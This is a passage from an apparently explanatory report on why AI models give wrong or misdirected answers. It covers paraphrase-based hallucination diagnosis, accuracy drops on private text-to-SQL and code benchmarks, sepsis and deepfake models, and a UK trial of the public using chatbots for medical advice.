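They also surveyed a small sample of the field, 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose "knowledge availability" (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has) as an important way to classify errors.

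The test asks the model the original question and repeats it with different wording, different instructions about how to answer, or different randomness settings. The pattern of replies determines whether the answer is labelled as misdirected or as a hallucination.

| Replies to the original question and its variants | Label |
|---|---|
| The original gets a right answer | Not a hallucination |
| The original doesn't, but at least one variant does | Semantic illusion |
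| None gets a right answer, and at least one reply expresses uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
| None gets a right answer, and every reply is confident | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. This resembles a misdirected answer because people answer the familiar question about Noah instead of the one they were asked.

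The labels describe how a model handles a question, not the reply a user saw. If one reworded version gets "I'm not sure", the question is labelled expressed uncertainty, even if the user received a confident falsehood. The split between confabulation and expressed uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the instructions. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions that the models got wrong were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know", changed these figures to 4% and 32%. Semantic illusions rose only from 62% to 64%.

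Kim and colleagues used generative AI tools to produce 30 paraphrases of each question and then checked them. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so they recommend using about ten, with little or no randomness in the replies. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit on how often the model cannot access the knowledge.

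They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and other short factual questions. The methods saw only the original questions. The figures below are averages for the methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. The two sets of labels differ only in whether the test included the "I don't know" instruction.

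| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, labels without "I don't know" | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with it | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels without it | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels with it | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The differences in correction are large, but those in detection are less certain. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points. The 50.4% figure covers the few confabulations that remained after the model was allowed to say it didn't know. Examining a model's internal states detected confabulations better than examining its wording, which is unsurprising when every reply sounds confident.

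Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on confabulations, but corrected only about 20% of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added text contains the particular fact the model lacks.

The result may be partly circular, because the test defines confabulations as the errors that rewording can't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the same gap appears with methods that don't use rewording. That answers much of the objection, but errors that rewording can fix are probably easier for other methods to fix too.

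### Diagnosing a wrong answer step by step

The re-elicitation test is one step in a longer diagnosis, which also has to establish whether the model understood the question.

Hallucinations can be found by comparing each claim in the reply with a reliable source, interpreting terms as the reply uses them. A false or unsupported claim is a hallucination, but the reply may also be misdirected, so finding one doesn't complete the diagnosis. A list of specific things to check helps even experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists assessed a model's answers about their own papers. Only one noticed invented citation details without help, and several more found them after receiving a checklist.

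**Relevance to the intended question.** The reviewer writes down the question that the reply would answer well and compares it with the one the sender meant. For the misdirected reply in the example, the first question would be "How does pregnancy affect multiple sclerosis?" The reviewer has to know what the sender meant, because the prompt alone doesn't settle it. If the claims are all true but the questions differ, the answer is misdirected. The remaining steps show whether the model could have answered the intended question.

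In the **re-elicitation test**, you ask the model the same question in about ten other wordings that add no information, and count the right answers. If some are right, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. Wrong answers about multiple sclerosis then show that it sometimes misreads the question, while false claims about the heart valve show that it understands the question but is unreliable on the facts.

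Ten wordings provide only weak evidence about a single question. For a typical semantic illusion, Kim and colleagues found that Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. If each attempt is independent, all ten would fail about 16% of the time for Gemma (0.83 to the tenth power) and 25% for Llama. More wordings are worth trying when the diagnosis will determine whether to adopt an expensive remedy.

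The **definition test** repeats the question with the specialist term, convention or missing context explained. The cardiologist could add "MS here means mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve", but shouldn't add that the condition makes pregnancy dangerous, because that would give away the answer. One right reply proves little, since a few rewordings may succeed without a definition, so it is better to add the definition to the same ten wordings and compare the number of right answers before and after. If none was right before and nine are right now, the model had the knowledge and misread the question.

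Sadi and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how often missing context is the cause. In 469 cases, a model attempted both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 cases and only on the incomplete version in 20. About 244 of the incomplete versions got wrong answers, so restoring the missing subject would have corrected about 40% of them. The rest were wrong either way. Removing a question's subject is a drastic change, and a firm's own messages may be missing more or less context, so the 40% doesn't apply directly to them.

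If the definition doesn't help, you can paste in a passage that contains the facts needed for the answer, such as the relevant part of a clinical guideline. If the model then answers correctly, that suggests it lacked those facts or couldn't recall them. If it is still wrong, its reasoning may be at fault, or the stored answer may be wrong.

| Reworded only | With the term defined | With the facts supplied | Likely cause |
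|---|---|---|---|
| Some right | Not needed | Not needed | The model has the knowledge but uses it unreliably |
| All wrong | Mostly right | Not needed | The model misread the question |
| All wrong | Still wrong | Mostly right | The model lacked the facts or couldn't recall them |
| All wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong | Faulty reasoning, or a wrong stored answer |

Without the definition test, the diagnosis could easily be wrong. Ten rewordings of the cardiologist's question might change the verb, the order of the clauses and the tone, but all still contain "MS". A model that reads this as multiple sclerosis would fail all ten times, and the re-elicitation test would label the error a confabulation, which Kim and colleagues interpret as knowledge that is probably absent or inaccessible. A hospital might then pay to retrain the model on cardiology it had already learned.

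Spelling out the abbreviation as "mitral stenosis" in one of the paraphrases would avoid the problem, but it would probably break the rules of the test. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the stored answer more likely, and this change probably would.

This weakness in the re-elicitation test is an inference; Kim and colleagues did not measure it. Their experiment used trivia questions, which are written for strangers to understand, so private shorthand probably caused few of the errors. It could cause far more in a hospital or an engineering firm, where natural rewordings of a question keep the same abbreviation.

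### Why a fact check can miss the problem

Many automatic checks split a reply into claims and look for support for each one in a reference source. If they never compare the reply with the question, a true account of multiple sclerosis passes even when "MS" in the question meant something else. Giving the model a search tool doesn't necessarily help, because a search for "MS" and "pregnancy" may return papers about multiple sclerosis, and the reply can then cite good evidence for every sentence.

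Another common check is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the replies as a warning. This can catch invented birthdays, which tend to differ from one attempt to the next. But if the model misreads the abbreviation the same way every time, the replies will agree.

Hao and colleagues asked seven models for lists of people or things that met several conditions, and measured how often replies that broke a condition were still factually accurate. The share ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the model, topic and difficulty. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's explanation of how they vary with model size contradicts its definition of the measure. They also mostly cover replies that ignored a condition rather than misread a term. Still, they indicate that a fact check alone would pass many replies that don't meet the request.

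To check relevance, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o split each request into separate requirements and judge whether the reply met each one. On 1,000 replies, this method's scores were much closer to human scores than those from asking a model directly how well the reply addressed the request (a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72, on a ten-point scale). But the method can fail on specialist inputs. If the checking model also takes MS to mean multiple sclerosis, it will write that into the requirements and approve the misdirected reply. The requirements should therefore come from somebody who knows what the sender meant.

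A model that misreads a request can also invent content. In another test, Hao and colleagues asked models to evaluate or compare several texts but left one out. Some models switched, with no notice in the answer, to a task they could do with the remaining texts, while others made up the missing article. GPT-4o handled the missing text perfectly in only 6% to 12% of cases, depending on the task, though newer models may do better.

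Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a case from aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air. An expert asked a model about "BVI noise", the noise from blade-vortex interaction, which occurs when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term whose initials don't match. It then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, consistently enough to convince a non-expert. Martin-Boyle and colleagues classify this as hallucination, and the expansion was false, but it also misdirected the rest of the answer.

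In such cases, it makes sense to correct the model's interpretation of the question before correcting its facts. Fixing the claims about sound sources would still leave an answer based on boundary value problems. If the expert defines BVI and asks again, any remaining false claims will be about the right subject, and a fact check can address them.

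## How far accuracy has fallen on specialised data

A model's accuracy can fall by anything from a few points to about seventy between a general benchmark and specialised data. These figures are hard to interpret because specialised inputs are usually less familiar to the model and also involve harder tasks. Research on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query, has gone furthest in separating the two effects.

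### Why a query can run cleanly and answer the wrong question

Companies keep records in databases, which are collections of tables, and retrieve them with queries in a language called SQL. In text-to-SQL, a model receives a question and a schema, which lists the tables and their columns, and writes the query. A scorer runs the model's query and a stored correct one, and marks the answer right if both return the same results. The share of right answers is the model's execution accuracy.

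A database rejects a query that breaks the rules of SQL or names a column that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the query matches the question. Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *BEAVER*, give the example of a question about the academic buildings an institution owns. If the model's query leaves out the conditions on building type and ownership, it runs without an error and returns an accurate list of every building, which doesn't answer the question. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures deceptive because the wrong data often looks plausible enough to act on.

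### Spider 2.0, from 21% to 90%

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built 632 problems from business uses of databases and tested OpenAI's o1-preview on them inside an agent, which is software that lets a model run queries, read the results and try again. The model solved 21.3% of the problems, compared with 91.2% on Spider 1.0, a benchmark from 2018, and 73.0% on BIRD, another older benchmark.

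Spider 2.0 would be harder than Spider 1.0 even for a human analyst. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, a correct query can run to over 100 lines, and the agent may first have to search documentation and program code. The 70-point fall in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

The result is also out of date. At the end of May 2026, the best system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard scored 90.31%. This leaderboard covers Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions with prepared documentation, and the lab has withdrawn the original setting. The Snow questions seem to have been about as hard for early systems as the original ones, since the lab's agent with o1-preview scores 23.58% on them.

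Much of the rise came from better software around the models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 10.55% in the lab's own agent and 63.80% in a system called DSR-SQL. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.78% in the lab's agent and 61.43% in one from the Chinese company Meituan. A different agent could not have helped this much if the models had simply lacked the knowledge to answer.

Some of the rise may have come from developers tuning their systems to the test. XLANG Lab released the answers to all the questions in December 2024, so developers have been able to check their results repeatedly. A firm will probably see accuracy below 90% on its own data warehouse (a large database that combines records from many systems).

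Wrong stored answers make the comparison even less certain. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow problems with public queries and found errors in 62.8% of them. In one problem, the stored query swaps latitude and longitude, so it searches for weather records in the wrong place. They also counted ambiguous questions as errors, so the stored answer wasn't wrong in every case. XLANG Lab updated the stored queries after the version Jin and Zhu audited, so the current error rate may be lower.

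The older benchmarks also contain errors. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of a standard subset of BIRD. When they corrected 100 BIRD questions, the accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and its rank rose from seventh to first among 16 systems. Alrashed and colleagues found that over two-thirds of apparent failures on Spider 1.0, BIRD and a third benchmark came from flawed stored answers. Because both old and new benchmarks contain errors, the published gap between them could be too large or too small.

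Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 can now score in the mid-80s on BIRD. Their own model, trained specifically for SQL, passed the human score of 92.96% on a corrected version of BIRD when they took the most common result from 16 attempts.

### BEAVER, with private warehouses

The questions in BEAVER concern three private data warehouses, which cover a university's administrative records, a research laboratory's computing cluster and a residential facility's housing system. Chen and colleagues have added results for newer models since the benchmark's release. The best result is 11.4%, from an agent called ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same agent scores 10.8% with GPT-5.2.

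Chen and colleagues contrast this with ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0. But XLANG Lab lists that score for ReFoRCE with OpenAI's o3, so the two results come from different models as well as different data.

Some of the difficulty comes from local vocabulary. A user may ask for rooms in the "Stata building", but the table of rooms lists that building only as 32, so the model has to find another table that links the two. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "J-term", MIT's name for a one-month term in January. It also notes that columns called "user_id" in different tables of a warehouse may refer to different things.

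BEAVER's queries are also much longer, averaging 317 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 37 in BIRD. They average 5.7 joins (steps that combine one table with another), compared with 0.9 in BIRD. To separate the effects of local knowledge and complexity, Chen and colleagues built groups of queries with one or both. The figures below are averages over seven models.

| Type of query | ReFoRCE | Prompt with a few worked examples |
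|---|---|---|
| Simple, needs local knowledge | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Complex, needs no local knowledge | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Complex, needs local knowledge | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Among queries that need local knowledge, ReFoRCE's accuracy is 26.6 points lower on complex queries than on simple ones. Among complex queries, needing local knowledge lowers its accuracy by only 1.8 points, though accuracy on complex queries is already low. A fourth group, simple queries that need no local knowledge, would show how much local knowledge lowers accuracy when it starts higher. Chen and colleagues generated such queries as building blocks but left them out of the benchmark. Even the queries that need no local knowledge use the warehouses' cryptic table names, so none of the figures measures accuracy on familiar data.

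In a further experiment, ReFoRCE averaged 9.5% without hints, 18.9% when the prompt named the right tables and columns and explained how to join them, and 25.9% when the prompt also contained the local facts and a breakdown of the question into steps. With all the hints, GPT-5.2 reached 30.1%.

Part of the gain from naming the tables comes from avoiding search errors rather than from better understanding. The full schemas don't fit in a prompt, so a search program first selects the tables that look most relevant. If it misses a table the query needs, the model can't write a correct query even if it understands the question.

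Most of the errors that remained with hints were in how the model built the query. In a sample of 275 errors, 46.8% involved the query's structure, such as grouping rows wrongly or choosing the wrong function, and 35.2% involved the choice of tables, columns or joins. Only 18.0% involved a missing or wrong condition, as in the example of the owned academic buildings.

Only 254 of the 9,128 queries come directly from the institutions' logs and reports. The researchers produced the others by recombining patterns from those queries, and experts checked the results. ReFoRCE scored 8.2% on the real queries and 9.5% on the synthetic ones, so the synthetic queries don't seem to have made the benchmark artificially hard. Chen and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how hard a database administrator would find the queries.

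### EntSQL, with private business rules

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison and uses 1,066 questions collected from business users in areas such as finance, treasury and human resources. For 96% of these questions, the right query depends on knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema, such as how the company defines a metric or when its financial year starts. Because the right answer depends on the company, this is concept shift unless someone gives the model the company's rules.

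Eight systems were tested with the question and schema alone, with a business document of several pages added, and with short extracts of the relevant rules in place of the document. The best system was Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Experts wrote queries for a sample of 212 questions under the same conditions.

| What the system or expert received | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
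|---|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| With the document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| With the relevant rules | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Without the rules, the experts failed two-thirds of the questions, so much of the difficulty came from missing information. With the rules, the experts gained 50.5 points and Claude Code gained 14.2. The remaining 63.7-point gap between them can't be due to missing definitions, and the experts' score shows that the task is possible.

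As with the definition test, the extracts fixed some of Claude Code's errors but left most of them, so a firm that supplies governed definitions (official written versions of its metrics) may still get wrong queries. Here too, accuracy was lower for longer queries. With the rules, Claude Code got 33.8% right when the correct query was under 200 tokens and 10.4% right when it was over 400.

Finance makes up a third of the questions, and the systems' average on those questions was close to zero even with the rules. Faulty stored answers can cause a score that low, but they are an unlikely cause here if finance also made up a third of the experts' sample, because the experts could hardly have reached 84% with most of the stored finance answers wrong.

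The expert comparison is also weakened because experts in a business area may already know its conventions, which would help them apply a short rule. Part of the 63.7 points could therefore come from unfamiliarity with the business that the extracts didn't remove.

### The same questions in another dialect

Database systems use different dialects of SQL. To extract the year from a date, SQLite users write `strftime('%Y', date_col)`, while MySQL users write `YEAR(date_col)`. Text-to-SQL benchmarks mostly use SQLite, but many companies don't.

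In *PolySQL*, Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from three benchmarks and copied the databases into five other systems. They then put the questions to 16 models, changing only the SQL dialect and including five guidelines on its syntax in each prompt. This comparison is much better controlled than those in Spider 2.0 or BEAVER, because the question and the correct result stay the same.

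Perlitz and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 10.1% but don't say whether this is in points or relative to the original score. Averaged across models, accuracy in their results is 48.8% on SQLite and 36.5% on the other dialects, a drop of 12.3 points, or about 25% of the SQLite accuracy. The reported 10.1% doesn't exactly match either figure, but it makes sense only as points.

They also classified the cases in which a model was right on SQLite and wrong in another dialect.

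| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong filter, join or other logic | 61.2% |
| Faults in the evaluation, such as an ambiguous stored query | 11.1% |
| Wrong grouping or totals | 10.9% |
| Invented tables or columns | 9.0% |
| Wrong syntax or functions for the dialect | 7.7% |

Invented tables and columns, the errors closest to hallucination here, account for less than a tenth of the total. Logic errors are more dangerous to a user because many of these queries run but return the wrong rows. Some answer a different question from the one asked, while others attempt the right question and get it wrong.

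The 61.2% figure for logic errors is probably too high. Another model sorted the errors, and it was told to prioritise logic errors over syntax errors. It was also told to count a mistake about data types, such as adding 7 to a date, as a logic error even if the database rejected the query. Many programmers would call that a dialect problem. The model's labels matched human labels in 90 of 100 cases, but that shows only that it applied the categories consistently.

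Some of the drop may also come from stricter rules rather than unfamiliar ones, because PostgreSQL rejects loosely typed data that SQLite accepts. The models tested are old, and current ones may lose less accuracy. The best of those tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 63.1% on SQLite to between 45.2% and 50.0% on other database systems.

The rankings also changed with the dialect. Llama 3.1 405B was second on SQLite but ninth on Snowflake, a commercial system, so a firm that chose a model for Snowflake by its SQLite score could have chosen badly.

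In *SQLMorph*, Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026) varied familiarity and difficulty separately, using modified BIRD questions to test three text-to-SQL systems with GPT-4o. When they replaced clear names with abbreviations, such as "WtTp" for "WaterTemperature", the words became less familiar but the work stayed the same, and accuracy fell by up to 17%. They also made the work harder on the same databases by adding joins to the queries and rewriting the questions to match, which lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

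On this evidence, unfamiliar names alone can lower accuracy about as much as extra joins can. But both figures are the worst results across systems, and their relative size depends on how heavily the researchers abbreviated the names and how many joins they added. A real warehouse has both cryptic names and long queries, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of the two.

### Public and private code

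Programming benchmarks let researchers compare models' accuracy on public data with their accuracy on data they are unlikely to have seen. *SWE-bench Verified* gives a model a software project's files and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported flawed tests and evidence that the benchmark had leaked into training data, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

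*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including 18 private ones from startups. Its tasks can take a professional hours or days. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* results, most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score on the public part of Pro was GPT-5's 23.3%. As with Spider 2.0, this fall reflects longer tasks as well as less familiar ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out that the programming languages changed too, from only Python in Verified to four languages in the public part of Pro.

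The comparison within SWE-bench Pro is closer. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, a drop of 4.9 points, or about a fifth. Scale Labs lists 731 public tasks and 276 private ones, so the margin of error on the difference is about 5.4 points, and chance alone could explain the drop. The private tasks could also be harder, because they come from different projects.

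OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If the public and private sets contain different shares of broken tasks, that would distort the accuracy gap between them.

It is also unclear how current models compare. According to Morph, an AI vendor, Scale AI's standardised public leaderboard had no entries for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra on September 14, 2026. A newer test, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), uses private code from real companies. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. But the test has only ten tasks, and it has no matching public set, so it can't show how far accuracy falls on private code.

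### Sepsis alerts and deepfake detectors

Accuracy also falls this way in models that don't write text. The Epic Sepsis Model predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often score such models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

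Epic, which makes hospital record software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Timing accounts for much of this gap. When the researchers also counted risk scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. By then a doctor may already have started treatment, so even accurate warnings may be of little use. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to the model's value on a ward, but it doesn't isolate how much accuracy fell because of the change of hospital.

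Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of real and faked videos, recordings and images that circulated online in 2024. Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that the AUC of freely available detectors was lower on this collection than on earlier benchmarks, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so halving a near-perfect score would leave a detector with almost no ability to tell real from fake. A 50% drop in AUC doesn't mean that the detectors missed half the fakes.

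Commercial detectors and detectors trained further on the new collection did better, but none matched human forensic analysts. The gain from further training suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop, since the extra examples didn't make the task itself easier. Newer fakes may also be harder for any system to detect, because the tools that make them have improved.

### Systems that held up in use

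AI can also do well outside a benchmark. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. Gommers and colleagues (2026), who reported the results in The Lancet, found no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

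Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well on storms that formed after it was trained. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reported that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It was about as good as the official forecasts at predicting storm strength.

Both results are comparisons with human experts, so neither shows that accuracy stayed the same as on a benchmark. The mammography result also comes from radiologists and AI working together. But for a hospital or a forecaster, improving on current practice matters more than matching an old benchmark score.

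Both tasks probably have an advantage over querying a private warehouse, because what counts as a cancer or a storm's path doesn't depend on one organisation's definitions. Every new mammogram or storm is still an unfamiliar input, so these systems mostly face covariate shift. A model that queries a company's data may also face concept shift.

### Results by setting

The comparison column gives a benchmark score where there is one, and otherwise the closest available reference.

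| Setting | Benchmark or comparison | Specialised data or field result | Date | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0, first result | 91.2% on Spider 1.0 | 21.3% | 2025 | Much longer queries, with errors in the stored answers |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, best system | 23.6% for an early agent on the same set | 90.3% | May 2026 | Public answers allow tuning |
| BEAVER | 62.9% on Spider 2.0 | 11.4% | 2024, since updated | Different model and more complex queries |
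| EntSQL | 84.0% for experts with the rules, on a sample | 6.8% without documents, 15.9% with them, 21.4% with the rules | 2026 | Experts may already know the business |
| PolySQL | 48.8% on SQLite | 36.5% on five other dialects | 2026 | Some dialects are stricter, and the models are old |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% on public code | 17.8% on private code | 2025 | Different tasks, and a gap within the margin of error |
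| Epic Sepsis Model | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | AUC of 0.63 | 2021 | Whether late warnings count |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | AUC on earlier benchmarks | AUC 50% lower | 2025 | Newer fakes may be harder to detect |
| Swedish mammography trial | 73.8% of cancers detected without AI | 80.5% with AI | January 2026 | Measures radiologists and AI together |
| DeepMind hurricane paths | Official forecasts | Up to 30% better at five days | September 2026 | Covers part of one season |

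## How far accuracy has fallen when real users write the prompts

People who write benchmark questions know which details the answer depends on, but someone asking a chatbot about their own headache often doesn't, and may leave out the symptom that would have changed the advice. The best evidence on how much this lowers accuracy comes from medicine, where one team tested the same models on the same cases with and without members of the public writing the prompts.

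### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve.

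Each participant read a scenario, chose a course of action as though they were the patient, and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this last group, the control, used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most people did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. A participant's list of conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

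The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
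| User picks the right course of action | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, identifying a relevant one in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The two groups did about equally well on the course of action.

### Where the right answer got lost

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell from 94.9% to 68.6% when users wrote the messages, then by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

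The first loss comes from users leaving out symptoms and asking different questions. The researchers' prompt asked for all relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask, "Could this be related to stress?" A model can answer that without naming the condition on the doctors' list, even if it would have named it when asked for a full list. So not all of the 26-point drop comes from the model misunderstanding the patient.

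The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so scoring the model's replies would not detect it. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. If they had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% would have been right, so users were barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The models contributed to this loss by suggesting about two wrong conditions for every right one.

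The two losses aren't perfectly separate. Some users may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. If so, users left more of the model's good suggestions unused than the 34 points indicate.

Accuracy fell less for the course of action. The models alone averaged 56.3% and their users averaged 43.0%, while guessing would give 20%. For Llama 3, the difference could be due to chance. Users of all three models and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

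The 68.6% figure is more relevant if a nurse reads each conversation and decides what to do. If patients decide for themselves, the relevant figure is the accuracy of their decisions.

### What the conversations looked like

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, and the model missed the diagnosis.

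In two of the 30 conversations, the model wrote about a single term the user had mentioned, which wasn't central to the case, instead of addressing the user's symptoms. The terms were "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and "Saudi Arabia". Thirty conversations are too few to give a useful rate for these misdirected answers. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

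Another model filled in a missing detail wrongly, recommending a partial US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK. In two other conversations, the model answered correctly, then added wrong answers when the user supplied more details. Some users did correct the model's mistakes. In a conversation about the kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right conclusion.

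The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two users who told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Both were describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and consider taking painkillers, and sent the other to the emergency room. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, and Bean told the newspaper that very small differences in wording have very large effects.

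The word "suddenly" matters to a doctor, so some difference between the replies makes sense. But GPT-4o can also answer the same message differently each time, so one pair of conversations can't show that leaving out the word caused the bad advice. The omission doesn't excuse the advice either, because a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how quickly the headache started. When a message lacks a detail that decides the answer, the right reply is often to ask for it, and a benchmark whose questions include every necessary detail doesn't test whether a model will do so.

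### Why exam scores and simulated patients didn't predict the result

A developer could hope to foresee such failures with a cheaper test. Bean and colleagues tried two.

They first tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA benchmark, chosen to cover the same conditions as the scenarios. Exam scores were higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions for all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their accuracy on the course of action for 26. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores also hardly correlated with users' results, so they were little use for predicting which scenarios would go badly. Noise could partly explain the weak correlation, because some scenarios had very few matching questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage.

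The second test replaced each human participant with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and describe the symptoms in lay terms. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. Their choices also varied far less than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

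If the simulation had predicted people's results well, real users would have scored about ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and all zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

Newer simulators may do better because they learn from what real users type. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing medical diagnosis, uses a model trained on what users wrote in real ChatGPT conversations, so its patients can hedge and leave things out. But *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of training dataset affects both how simulated users behave and what researchers conclude about the assistant.

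### Whether the medical result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone could recover little of the loss in naming conditions, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full details. To recover more, current models would have to be better at asking about missing symptoms, or at presenting a few suggestions so that a layperson can choose between them. They may well have improved at both, but only another trial with real users would show whether they have.

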